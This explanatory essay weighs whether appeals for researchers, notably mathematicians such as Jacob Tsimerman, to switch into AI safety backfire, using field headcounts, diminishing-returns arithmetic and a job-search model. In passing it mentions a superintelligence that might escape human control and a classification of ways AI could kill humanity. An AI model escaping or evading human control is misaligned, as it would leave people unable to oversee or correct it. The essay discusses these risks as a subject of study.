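# Do calls for researchers to switch into AI safety backfire? The arguments and the talent-pipeline evidence

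## The calls to switch, and what it would mean for them to backfire

AI safety is the technical, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The field is still small, but it grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers. Some of that growth came from public interest in AI, and much of the rest came from deliberate recruitment. Career advisers, funders and lately some famous scientists have urged people to pivot, which means leaving an established career or research field to seek work in AI safety.

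Many critics of these calls share the worry about AI. They argue that most people who respond won't find a job in the field, that the field has too few experienced people to supervise them, that other good work loses staff and donors, and that some recruits will end up making AI companies stronger. If they are right, a call can make things worse even by the standards of the person who made it.

### Who makes the calls

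For most of its history, 80,000 Hours recommended careers across many causes. In 2025 it turned mainly to AI. It conceded at the time that the choice had downsides and described it as "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

Its current pitch is that people can start helping quickly and in many ways. In May 2026 its cofounder Benjamin Todd discussed his new book of career advice with Zershaaneh Qureshi, an interviewer for the organisation's podcast. Todd said that people with no background in AI can get into operations, communications or policy roles "in just a couple of months". He recommends starting with eleven readings and an introductory course, then asking people at target organisations how to become the best candidate within three months, applying widely, and producing a piece of work to show employers. But he does not want everybody to plan for the fastest scenario. The futures he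 describes range from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and he thinks a new graduate and a senior government official should time their efforts differently. People who keep their current jobs can donate, spread accurate ideas and build political support for a pause.

Older advice encouraged more patience. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, wrote on his blog Cold Takes in 2023 that rushing into a job that was a mediocre fit was a mistake. He thought some people would do better to stay out of AI jobs and build skills until they found a great fit, and that a "time to be a hero" attitude could do harm. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon described people who had put parts of ordinary life on hold because they thought of AI risk as an emergency, and looked for principles for doing this sanely.

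Field-builders, who recruit, train, place and support people in the field, go further than the advisers. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on a Coefficient Giving team that gave away over $150 million in 2025, addresses people already in the field in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She argues that many of those who only just cleared the hiring bar at research and policy organisations would achieve more by founding or helping to start organisations that recruit and train others. A commenter on her essay asked why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should work on AI safety, and reported meeting dozens of people who seemed pressured to do so whatever their skills or interests. Another commenter replied that the world was in an emergency and that "a lot of people should" abandon their current work for it, though not everyone.

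Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey in which her team asked 329 people to name, unprompted, the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding, a quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Bergal warns that the sample was ad hoc, that some respondents came through the recruiting organisations themselves, and that people may have had the funder in mind because the funder was asking. Even allowing generously for these problems, recruitment clearly changes careers. The survey doesn't show whether those changes did good. It covered people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so anyone who answered a call, found no work in the field and went back to an old job was unlikely to appear in it.

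### Mathematics in 2026

The appeals to mathematicians came from a fellow mathematician, after AI systems had started to take over part of their work.

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had worried about AI for years. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch published a classification of the ways AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he had stopped taking graduate students who were not engaging with AI, because he was unsure what future mathematics had. In late July 2026 he received the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture. When the four winners were asked at the press conference what they would do next, Tsimerman said he was about to join OpenAI to work on safety.

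According to a later account by the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman switched because he feared that AI could kill everyone and because he did not see much future for the kind of mathematical research he enjoyed. Arguments about pivoting usually give the second reason too little attention. Somebody who expects their old career to lose its value gives up less by leaving it, so a number theorist may see little to lose in a switch that looks reckless to a cancer researcher. Tsimerman also told a newspaper that the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning lab, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Rieger, 2026).

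Accounts differ on how completely Tsimerman left his field. Rieger says he is leaving the university. Cohen describes a leave of absence and insists that he is not leaving mathematics, since he wants to apply its formal language and methods of verification to AI. Gowers writes that Tsimerman was giving up mathematical research. The announcement drew harsh criticism, as Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reported in Germany. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. The argument behind the joke is that extraordinary ability in one line of work may be of little use in another, and the first line of work loses it either way.

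In early September Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes an institute in the San Francisco Bay Area with no tie to any company or larger institution, and leaves unclear what became of the OpenAI post. MAISI will run somewhat like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and its first full research semester will begin in January 2027. It will skip peer review when that gets an idea out faster. Tsimerman appeals to his colleagues' temperament as much as their technique, saying that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence and that mathematicians are used to working where nobody knows the answer. He says he doesn't care about credit and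 would be "thrilled to be scooped".

Gowers, a Fields medallist, gave the project heavily hedged support in October. He had agreed to sit on MAISI's scientific advisory panel, though he was not an expert and did not fully share Tsimerman's concern. Because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He also agreed that mathematical training suits people to contribute. He reports that Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more for safety than better theory from mathematicians, but still believes the situation needs "all hands on deck". Gowers adds a short calculation in which even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies the effort.

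Gowers joined a panel, read a book in a day and wrote a long blog post meant to nudge people a little further towards taking the problem seriously. Newspapers could easily report this as two great mathematicians telling everyone else to switch, which would misrepresent him. Tsimerman's experience is a poor guide to what other people can expect, because he had an offer before he announced anything, apparently had a professorship to go back to, and had an institute to direct within weeks.

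### How researchers have received the appeals

Until recently, most academics dismissed the field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from late 2025, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that they saw it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compares the feeling to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. That mood has partly passed, since she also calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students for it. But more enthusiasm for the topic would not remove one source of the suspicion. The field grew up around its own funders, forums and friendships, mostly in the Bay Area and London, so an invitation to work on a technical problem could sound like an invitation to join a community and adopt its beliefs.

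Interviews from before the current boom show more indifference than hostility. Vael Gates spoke to close to 100 AI researchers in 2021 and 2022, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, though awareness must be far higher now. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises what they said about working on it. Some thought it important and intended to, or had already tried. Others felt unqualified, or wanted a larger literature to exist first. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, held more than 100 similar conversations with academics and afterwards advised people to explain the problem rather than try to convert anyone. The survey analysis also reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, those with five years of experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research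 than their seniors. That difference may have changed less since then than awareness has. If it still holds, broad appeals will bring in mostly junior people. 80,000 Hours says the field already has plenty of those, but few experienced managers.

One mathematician who had been explaining the case for extinction risk to colleagues said they responded with incredulous stares in 2025. In 2026 they still stared, but they also asked "So what should I do now?", and the mathematician had no good answer. Senior mathematicians were leaving for AI companies without having considered the risk, and talking them out of joining seemed much easier than steering them into useful alignment research.

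Others also want more people in AI safety, but not by the route Tsimerman first took. In *Mathematicians need to act*, a polemic from August 2026, the Caltech doctoral student Tasmin tells colleagues not to work for AI companies in any capacity, paid or unpaid, and then to work in AI safety, "but judiciously". Tasmin thinks it critically important that more people work in safety, but doubts that the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic do good on balance. Tasmin also predicts that talented young people will come to believe they add nothing to mathematics, and that AI companies will hire them into safety departments to solve problems the companies are creating.

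Po-Shen Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, argues that safety does not require leaving one's field. Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, observes that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. If humans want to stay in charge, he argues, they have to steer AI wherever it controls something that matters, from banking to drinking water, and only people who know those fields can do that. He counts far more of these control points than experts to staff them. He therefore expects skilled jobs to multiply, and says AI companies must slow down to the pace of the people who can oversee their systems, or disasters will slow them. On this view, a water engineer who retrains as an alignment researcher has left the job where the danger will arise. The argument is weakest on who pays for this oversight, because it relies on disasters, or the fear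 of them, to make employers keep human experts in charge where a machine would be cheaper.

### From first interest to a lasting post

People usually reach a career in AI safety through a series of stages that the field calls the talent pipeline. Interest starts with a book, a video, a university group or a conference. Many then take an introductory course; BlueDot Impact, which runs the best-known ones, has reached more than 7,000 people. The next step is often a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which newcomers do supervised work. MATS pairs them with research mentors, GovAI trains people for policy work, and the Tarbell Fellowship places writers in newsrooms. After that come job applications, a first job and, for some, a senior post from which they can supervise others. Plenty of people skip or repeat a stage, and there is no standard route into field-building. Each stage is limited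 by its number of places, mentors or vacancies. A call to switch adds people at the start, but how many end up working in the field depends heavily on the tightest limit.

### Four ways a call could backfire

Critics who say that calls to switch backfire may mean that the person who switches ends up worse off, that AI safety suffers as a field, that other causes and disciplines lose more than AI safety gains, or that AI itself becomes more dangerous. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

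The easiest harm to picture is to the person who switches, who may lose salary, seniority, a few years, and sometimes health. A researcher commenting a few years ago on *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see* described many people who had changed career, gone through some programmes, and got stuck as junior researchers without a full-time post. Such losses are real, but they don't prove that anyone advised these people badly, since a person can knowingly take a long shot and fail. The complaint against an adviser becomes serious when the adviser knew the odds were poor and didn't mention them.

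Calls to switch can harm the field even when every recruit is content. 80,000 Hours warns that newcomers may do a bad job or alienate potential allies, and that clumsy outreach may put off the most capable people, who have high standards and good alternatives. Bergal adds that recruiters can misrepresent key ideas to large audiences or empower people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and donor convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives of the wider movement. Both believe that the good has outweighed the harm. 80,000 Hours argues that outreach mostly prompts people to think harder about their careers, that people notice when advice does not suit them, and that few give up on the subject after one bad impression. But it acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Their reactions would test the last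 of these arguments, and without them 80,000 Hours is basing its optimism on the experience of people who stayed in touch.

Losses elsewhere are opportunity costs, meaning everything a person gives up by switching, including the value of their old work to other people. The charity that fed the homeless loses an experienced worker. If Tasmin is right, mathematics may lose a generation. How bad these losses look depends mostly on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is, and figures on fellowships or job applications can't settle that disagreement. People who put a serious probability on human extinction within a decade will accept large losses to number theory for a small gain in safety, a trade that others will find absurd.

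The most serious complaint is that recruitment makes AI more dangerous. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good so far, by advertising the economic potential of AI and so speeding its progress, or by tying safety to liberal politics and so slowing political coordination. Another commenter under Bergal's essay loosely attributed the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier recruitment by people worried about extinction, which would make the overall record of recruitment strongly negative. Bergal disagrees, and jobs at AI companies remain the main point of dispute. Unlike the other complaints, this one can't be answered by better recruiting. If safety work at AI companies speeds up the development of dangerous systems, more capable recruits will speed it up more.

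A single call can fail on one of these counts and succeed on another. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, that only a small fraction of them have what the employer wants, and that the best candidate is often much better than the second-best. If a call adds one outstanding applicant and 200 others who spend months preparing and get nothing, the field gains, perhaps a good deal, but most of the people who listened lose. Tsimerman, by contrast, has done well out of his pivot, but he now has much less time for mathematics, and the effect on the danger from AI depends on research that MAISI has yet to start.

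Results also depend on who hears the call. Much of what 80,000 Hours publishes is aimed at narrower groups than its slogans are. Readers of its *What should you do next?* first say whether they work at a leading AI company, hold political or public influence, or have professional skills that bear on how people build or use AI. The guide then gives company staff examples of employees who used their position to press for changes or left for government or independent research, and tells lawyers, teachers and financiers that they can influence how their own professions respond. Some of this advice involves no change of career. *AI safety technical research* tells people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science that they will probably suit theoretical alignment research. That advice is close to Tsimerman's appeal and excludes most people.

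A general call has no such filter, and the wrong people may act on it. Some able people stay away because they underrate themselves, while others keep applying although their talents lie elsewhere. A commenter under Bergal's essay said that Kairos, which runs a research mentorship programme, has tried to help both groups through its decision emails, by nudging some applicants to consider other options and encouraging those who might read too much into a rejection. Kairos can try this because it sees each person's application, whereas a speaker on a podcast or at a press conference has to give everyone the same advice.

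## How much one more person adds to the field

The simplest and best argument for the calls is that AI may kill everyone, hardly anyone works on preventing it, and the work helps, so one more worker matters a good deal. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its introductory article, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, makes five core claims, the last of which is that work on the problem is "tractable and neglected".

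Neglectedness is how few people or resources a problem has relative to its size. It matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the most useful tasks and leave the rest to those who come later. A new researcher in a field of 1,000 may do something that nobody else would have done, while one in a field of 100,000 will mostly do things that somebody else would have got round to.

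The size of the problem can also weigh on a person's conscience. Gowers admits that he had avoided reading about extinction risk. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. But his effort might still achieve very little, depending on how many people already work on the problem and what one more person can do.

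### Counting the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the best public estimate of the field's size, about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. About 600 did technical work at 67 active organisations, and 500 did policy, governance, advocacy and similar work at another 49. The same author's 2022 figures were 300 for technical work and 100 for the rest, so the field nearly tripled in three years.

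The author listed every organisation they found, looked at its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made "an intuitive guess" at its number of staff. At the big AI companies, the count included only teams working full-time on technical safety. It excluded academics who split their week between alignment and ordinary language-model research. In a note added to an older discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the author suspected that safety work in universities had grown faster than the organisations on the list, which would make the true number much higher. A commenter on the 2025 count noticed that its figures for past years had all gone up since the 2022 version, and guessed that it was still missing a third to a half of the field. That would put the real figure between 1,650 and 2,200. The list also included one organisation twice, which inflated the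 count.

The published growth rates are less reliable than the headcount. The post gives 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. But it treats each organisation as having had its present staff since it was founded, so the rates leave out hiring at existing organisations. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts gives 26% a year for technical staff and 71% for non-technical staff, though some of that increase must come from organisations that the author missed in 2022.

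The research fellowship MATS commissioned a fuller headcount in spring 2026. *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, written by the contractor who did the searching, describes the difficulties. Some people held positions at several organisations at once, often because they had funded them. Contractors, including the one doing the count, appeared on no team page. One fellowship for young researchers devoted perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk, so it was hard to say how many of its staff to count. Many organisations were just websites that somebody had built in a weekend and never updated.

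Looser definitions give larger totals. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers, but an automated citation check found that the figure in its source was for a few thousand people working on various major AI risks. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That may be fair for the companies whose staffing she was estimating, but it is too low for the whole field.

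The one sound figure to compare with these is from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which estimated that 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. It counted only people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI, not the much larger number who use AI tools in other jobs. On the 2025 count of safety workers, there is one worldwide for every 470 US developers. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because most of those developers have nothing to do with the most advanced models and some of the safety workers are probably among them. Correcting for these problems would change the ratio a great deal but wouldn't make the safety field look large.

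The gap may also be widening. A commenter on the 2025 count pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees to 3,000 since 2021 and that the number of machine learning papers was doubling every two years, and estimated that AI development was growing 30 to 40% a year. If so, AI safety can add people every year and still become more neglected relative to AI development. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar gap in results, with models becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

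### Diminishing returns

Suppose the field's total progress is k ln N, where N is the number of people in the field, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant that reflects how important and tractable the problem is. One more person adds k ln(N + 1) − k ln N, which is very close to k/N when N is large. That is about k/1,000 in a field of 1,000 people and half as much in a field of 2,000.

One reason to use a logarithm is that people do the most useful things first. Another is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. If it could take anywhere from ten people to a hundred thousand, and each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to be the one that suffices, then growing from 100 people to 1,000 adds as much to the chance of success as growing from 1,000 to 10,000. The 2025 count gives one person for Newton's law of gravitation and 400,000 for the Apollo programme as the extremes,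 and concludes from some projects in between that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Its author got the staffing figures from ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide. But if success does take a few thousand people, the field is still too small, and each recruit is worth more than k/N until it reaches that size.

By the formula, someone who joined a field of 400 in 2022 added 2.75 times as much as someone joining a field of 1,100 in 2025. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS found a forum post about alignment careers from mid-2022 and similarly imagined that the people who followed it then must now be some of the most influential in the world.

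Under this formula, a mass appeal can add nearly as much per person as a single recruit would. If a call brings 100 people into a field of 1,000, together they add k ln 1.1, or about 0.095k, which is 95% of what they would have added if each had contributed as much as the first. Because k/N is never negative, diminishing returns can make a recruit nearly useless but not harmful. Anyone who argues that the calls backfire therefore needs to identify a harm that the formula leaves out.

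The k/N estimate treats workers as interchangeable, although 80,000 Hours itself says that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the next. Someone ten times as productive as the average recruit adds about ten times k/N, and someone in the wrong job may add nothing. The estimate also assumes that newcomers have enough supervision. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found that a lack of senior researchers was limiting how many people organisations could take on. Finally, the estimate assumes that each recruit increases N, but N stays the same if the recruit takes a post that another capable candidate would have filled.

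The value of one more person also depends on whether people can work in parallel without getting in one another's way. The nearest thing to evidence comes from a dispute about AI companies. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a company's staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood thinks Anthropic is implying a figure of around 40, which it considers far too high. If Redwood is right and progress grows as a power of research labour, doubling a field cuts the value of the next person by about a third, compared with half if progress grows logarithmically. This probably overstates the value of adding people to large fields, because five people have to explain things to each other and so seldom get as much done as one person working five times as fast.

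### Gowers's eight million lives

To support the appeal to mathematicians, Gowers writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is a thousandth of the world's population of more than eight billion people. The figure is an average over possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the mathematicians make no difference, and in the remaining case they save everybody.

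The calculation works only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, as when a risk falls from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians instead reduced a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size, the answer would be about 800,000. Gowers gives no reason for choosing 0.1% and introduces it with "if", so it is best read as an illustration of how small an effect would be worth having.

More importantly, the 0.1% is what mathematicians might achieve together, so a number theorist deciding whether to switch can't claim all eight million lives. If 1,000 mathematicians achieved the reduction between them, the average would be a little over 8,000 lives each. That average overstates what the person still deciding would add, because it includes the early arrivals who took the best problems. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of mathematicians, the thousandth adds about 1,200 lives. With 10,000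 mathematicians and the same total effect, the last one adds about 90.

Saving ninety lives would still be an extraordinary achievement for one career, and saving 1,200 even more so. Gowers's argument therefore still holds after the division, which I suspect is why so many people find such arguments persuasive. But the same arithmetic applies to harm. If there is a comparably small chance that mathematicians who move into AI will bring dangerous systems closer, the expected deaths also run into the millions, and the net effect could be positive or negative. Nobody can measure a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of extinction. The calculation shows that the stakes justify a lot of effort if there are already grounds to think the effort will help.

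### One problem or many

*AI Safety: a short FAQ for mathematicians*, by a mathematician who writes as alkjash, argues that AI safety can use many people because it isn't a single problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Making an AI reliably hold the values its makers intended is a technical problem, while choosing those values is closer to moral philosophy. If several powerful AIs end up keeping each other in check, their interactions raise hard questions in game theory. A pause in AI development would need political activists, and also engineers who can work out how to detect secret model training. Alkjash therefore considers AI safety everyone's problem, like the Second World War, when mathematicians contributed to cryptography, ballistics and the atomic bomb.

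Some of these problems already look like mathematics. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if the players are programs that can read each other's code, a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes it possible to build programs that reliably cooperate. A logician could start on such questions without first becoming a machine learning engineer.

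The variety of problems makes it easier for people to work in parallel, but it raises the value of one more person less than it seems to. If a field of 1,000 people is split evenly across ten equally important problems, a newcomer joins 100 people on a problem worth a tenth of the whole, and so adds (k/10)/100, which is k/1,000 again. A newcomer adds more when the crowding is uneven, for example ten times as much if one of the ten problems has only ten people on it. The many-problems argument therefore supports choosing the right problem, and a general call to join the field does little to help people choose. The wartime comparison has the same weakness, since governments could direct mathematicians to the work that needed them.

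The items on the list are also not all separate problems. alkjash distinguishes keeping a superintelligence under human control from making one that would treat people well even if it escaped control, and says that many researchers believe only one of these is possible or ethical. If they are right, some of the field is working on an approach that will fail. The record of the more theoretical approaches is also discouraging. *Have we already lost?*, an assessment from April 2026, lists several ambitious attempts to solve large parts of alignment and finds that none has "really paid off in a massive way". That could mean these approaches need more good mathematicians, or that k is small for the work mathematicians would most like to do.

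### Retraining while AI takes over the research

The field grows while people retrain. If it grows by 21% a year, someone who retrains for two years joins a field nearly 50% larger and, by the logarithmic formula, adds about a third less than if they had started immediately. Automation could make a much bigger difference to how much they add.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Outsiders can't check all of their reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*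 (2026).

Safety research is changing in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each team tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. A group of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents had far more hours than the humans, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Humans also chose the problem and decided how to score it, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

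People who think this makes switching urgent point to what the humans still did. They argue that if AI can carry out almost any experiment, whoever chooses the experiments directs an enormous amount of work, and that good choices will count for more now than after the important systems exist. alkjash adds that language models can now do the tedious parts of machine learning for a newcomer, which leaves "research taste", the ability to pick the right questions, and claims that nobody has better taste than mathematicians. In the formula, if AI makes every researcher five times as productive, total progress becomes k ln(5N), which is k ln 5 + k ln N, and one more person still adds k/N, the same as before.

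The argument that retraining is pointless instead treats AI systems as extra researchers. If the equivalent of 10,000 of them join a field of 1,000 people, the next human adds k/11,000, an eleventh of what they would have added before. Anthropic gives some reason to expect this. It looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The figures show the models' judgement improving quickly, but not that it is better than the researchers' overall, since the sample included only moments when the human had chosen badly. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

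Both pictures are partly true now, and newcomers get the worse part of each. Junior researchers traditionally learn by running experiments that someone else has specified, which is the work AI now does best. The people MATS interviewed said automation was raising the bar for human contribution. A mathematician who spends a year learning to run experiments may end up with a skill that AI can replace for a few dollars an hour. Taste might stay valuable for longer, but a mathematician's taste comes from years of doing mathematics, and alkjash offers no evidence that it carries over to choosing problems in AI safety.

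How long the preparation takes therefore matters more than whether time is short. If useful human research has three years left, someone who retrains for two years can work for one, while someone who retrains for six months can work for two and a half. If it has ten years left, they can work for eight years and nine and a half years respectively, so the longer retraining makes little difference. People who expect AI to take over soon have good reason to look for work that uses what they already know. A lawyer who can start next month on the rules for inspecting data centres loses almost none of the three years.

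## When a career switch is a good gamble, and for whom

Most people who answer a call can't start right away because they have to find an employer first, and some give up their salaries while they look. *Mid-career people* is a 2022 post for followers of effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its alternative title was a message to the author's younger self: "quit your job and start doing 'EA work'".

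In 2025 Dan MacKinlay built a mathematical model of when advice like this benefits the person who takes it and when it benefits the field. He was thinking mainly of 80,000 Hours. He complained that advisers can sincerely recommend gambles that mostly fail, and that nobody has the figures to tell whether finding good people justifies so much failure. The model shows which figures matter but can't supply them, and its most alarming result rests on a mistake.

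### Alice's six months

Alice, MacKinlay's invented example, is a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She has saved enough to live for six months without a salary, and wants to use that time to prepare and apply for advertised jobs in AI safety. If she gets an offer, she starts at once, and otherwise she goes back to her old job.

MacKinlay measures both pay and impact in dollars. A year's work that does as much good as a $100,000 donation counts as $100,000, and someone who cares more about impact than about their own spending can give impact extra weight. Alice's annual gain from switching, D, is the new job's total minus the old job's total, which includes any donations she would stop making.

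Suppose she sends r applications a year, each with the same chance p of success, and a year of searching costs her c in lost pay and progress. Later gains count for less, at a discount rate of d a year, so a job that is better by D every year is worth D/d in all. With d = 1/3 this comes to three years' worth, which would suit someone who expects AI to take over the work in about three years. While she searches, Alice can expect offers at a rate of rp a year. Each is worth D/d, so the search pays when rpD/d is greater than c, or in other words when

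p > cd/(rD).

If she is willing to search for at most T years, the expected value of the whole attempt is

(rpD/d − c) × (1 − e^(−(rp + d)T)) / (rp + d).

The second part is the expected length of the search, with later months discounted. It is always positive, so a longer search makes a good gamble better and a bad one worse, but doesn't change whether a gamble is good or bad.

With c = $50,000, d = 1/3, r = 24 and D = $50,000, Alice breaks even if each application has a 1/72 chance of success, or about 1.4%. At that rate, she has about a 15% chance of getting a job within six months. If her chance per application were 2%, the attempt would be worth about $9,000 to her on average, although it would still fail nearly four times in five. A high failure rate therefore doesn't prove that people were wrong to try or that others were wrong to encourage them.

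The formula makes a switch harder to justify for people who think time is short. If Alice expects human work on safety to matter for only one more year, she needs a 39% chance of finding a job within six months, compared with 5% if she expects it to matter for ten years. Urgency might also make each year's work more valuable, but D would have to triple to cancel the difference between a three-year and a one-year horizon.

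A gain of $50,000 a year is also generous, since MacKinlay's Alice would give up $78,000 a year in pay and donations if she got the job. If her new work were worth $100,000 a year, she would gain only $22,000 and would need about a 32% chance of success in six months. MacKinlay also thinks it optimistic to assume that she could return to her old job. If failure cost her another $30,000, for example through a lower salary, she would need about a 28% chance instead of 15%, even with the original $50,000 gain.

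Some people apply much faster than Alice. In *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, a career changer describes applying for 27 jobs in the first four months of 2025, a rate of 81 a year. At that pace the break-even chance is 0.4% per application. The chance needed over six months is still 15%, because the formula depends on the number of offers a year, not the number of applications behind them. The same person kept going through 50 rejections. Someone with a 1.4% chance per application would get no offers from 50 applications about half the time, so a long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it seems.

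Rejections are stronger evidence if applications tend to succeed or fail together, as MacKinlay thinks they do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that employers want someone like Alice, in which case each application has a 10% chance of success, and a 70% chance that she will never get an offer. Her average chance per application starts at 3%, more than twice the break-even figure. After ten rejections it has fallen to 1.3%, which is below break-even, so she should stop. If she resigned before applying, she has lost five months' pay by then. MacKinlay advises people to apply for a few jobs before resigning, which is a much cheaper way to learn whether employers want them.

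### How many applicants the field can use

A gamble that is good for Alice may not be good for the field, because other people want the same jobs. Let N now be the number of applicants in a year and K the number of posts. MacKinlay assumes that applicants don't know how good they are, while employers know exactly and always choose the best K.

A newcomer gets a post with probability K/N. A newcomer who gets one displaces somebody else, so the field gains only the difference in impact between the newcomer and the best person turned away. How much this displacement matters depends on how widely people differ. MacKinlay starts with an exponential distribution, in which most people are fairly ordinary and very good ones are rare. If the mean impact is m, people who clear a bar exceed it by m on average, however high the bar is. A newcomer who gets a post therefore adds m on average, and the average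 across all newcomers is Km/N.

With 24 posts and a mean impact of $100,000 a year, adding one more applicant to a pool of N people adds $2.4 million divided by N each year. MacKinlay compares this with the public cost of a failed attempt, which he counts as the $18,000 a year that Alice would have donated. He leaves out her lost pay, which he treats as a private matter. The two figures are equal at about 133 people, which is the best pool size because each applicant beyond that costs more than they add.

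In a pool of 133 applicants, the 24 who get jobs do about $270,000 of good each, because employers have picked the best 18%. Anyone who took credit for all of it would overstate their contribution nearly threefold. If 1,000 people applied, the average successful applicant would do about $470,000 of good, but still only $100,000 more than the person they displaced. A more competitive job can look more impressive even if the typical successful applicant makes no more difference by taking it.

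Leaving out Alice's pay is reasonable if her old work did little good for anyone else. MacKinlay values that work at zero to the public, which may be fair for some software engineers, but most people who hear a general call already do useful work. If Alice's old work was worth $50,000 a year to others, the public cost would be $68,000 and the best pool size would fall to about 35.

### If a few people are extraordinary

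The result changes if ability is heavy-tailed, meaning a few people account for much of the total. Under the exponential distribution, one applicant in 22,000 is a "unicorn", MacKinlay's term for someone ten times as good as the average. His heavy-tailed alternative is the Fréchet distribution, whose tail parameter controls how quickly applicants become rarer as ability increases. With the same mean and a tail parameter of 2, about one applicant in 300 is a unicorn.

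Someone who gets a post in a large heavy-tailed pool may be far above the bar. With a tail parameter of 2, those who clear a high bar exceed it by about its own height, and the bar rises with the square root of N/K. One more applicant therefore adds about 0.56m × √(K/N). When the number of applicants quadruples, the amount the next one adds halves, whereas under the exponential it would fall to a quarter.

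How much this increases the best pool size depends on the cost of failure. At $18,000, the pool grows from 133 people to only about 240, though a still heavier tail, with a parameter of 1.5, would take it to 1,700. If a failed attempt costs the public only the equivalent of $3,000 a year, the pool grows from 800 to 8,500, or to about 370,000 with the heaviest tail. That last figure is absurd for 24 posts. It arises because the formula assumes that there is always someone better to find, but real populations are finite.

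So the strongest defence of broad appeals depends on a tail that nobody has measured for AI safety. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a calculation by a first-year student choosing a career, offers some indirect evidence from a 1989 study by Kyvik of Norwegian academics. The most productive fifth of tenured staff wrote half of the publications, and the most productive half wrote almost 85%. The exponential distribution, which has a light tail, gives 52% and 85%, while the heavier-tailed Fréchet with a tail parameter of 2 gives 50% and 76%, so the data slightly favour the light tail. But a count of publications gives a breakthrough the same weight as a routine paper, and these shares are weak evidence about the best one in a thousand researchers, where the two distributions differ most.

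Employers also have to recognise exceptional applicants. MacKinlay leaves out the time spent reading applications because, he argues, overwhelmed employers stop looking. But that undermines the case for a huge pool, because if an employer stops after 300 applications, the 301st applicant adds nothing, however good they are. MacKinlay admits that he is being optimistic about how well the field can sort people.

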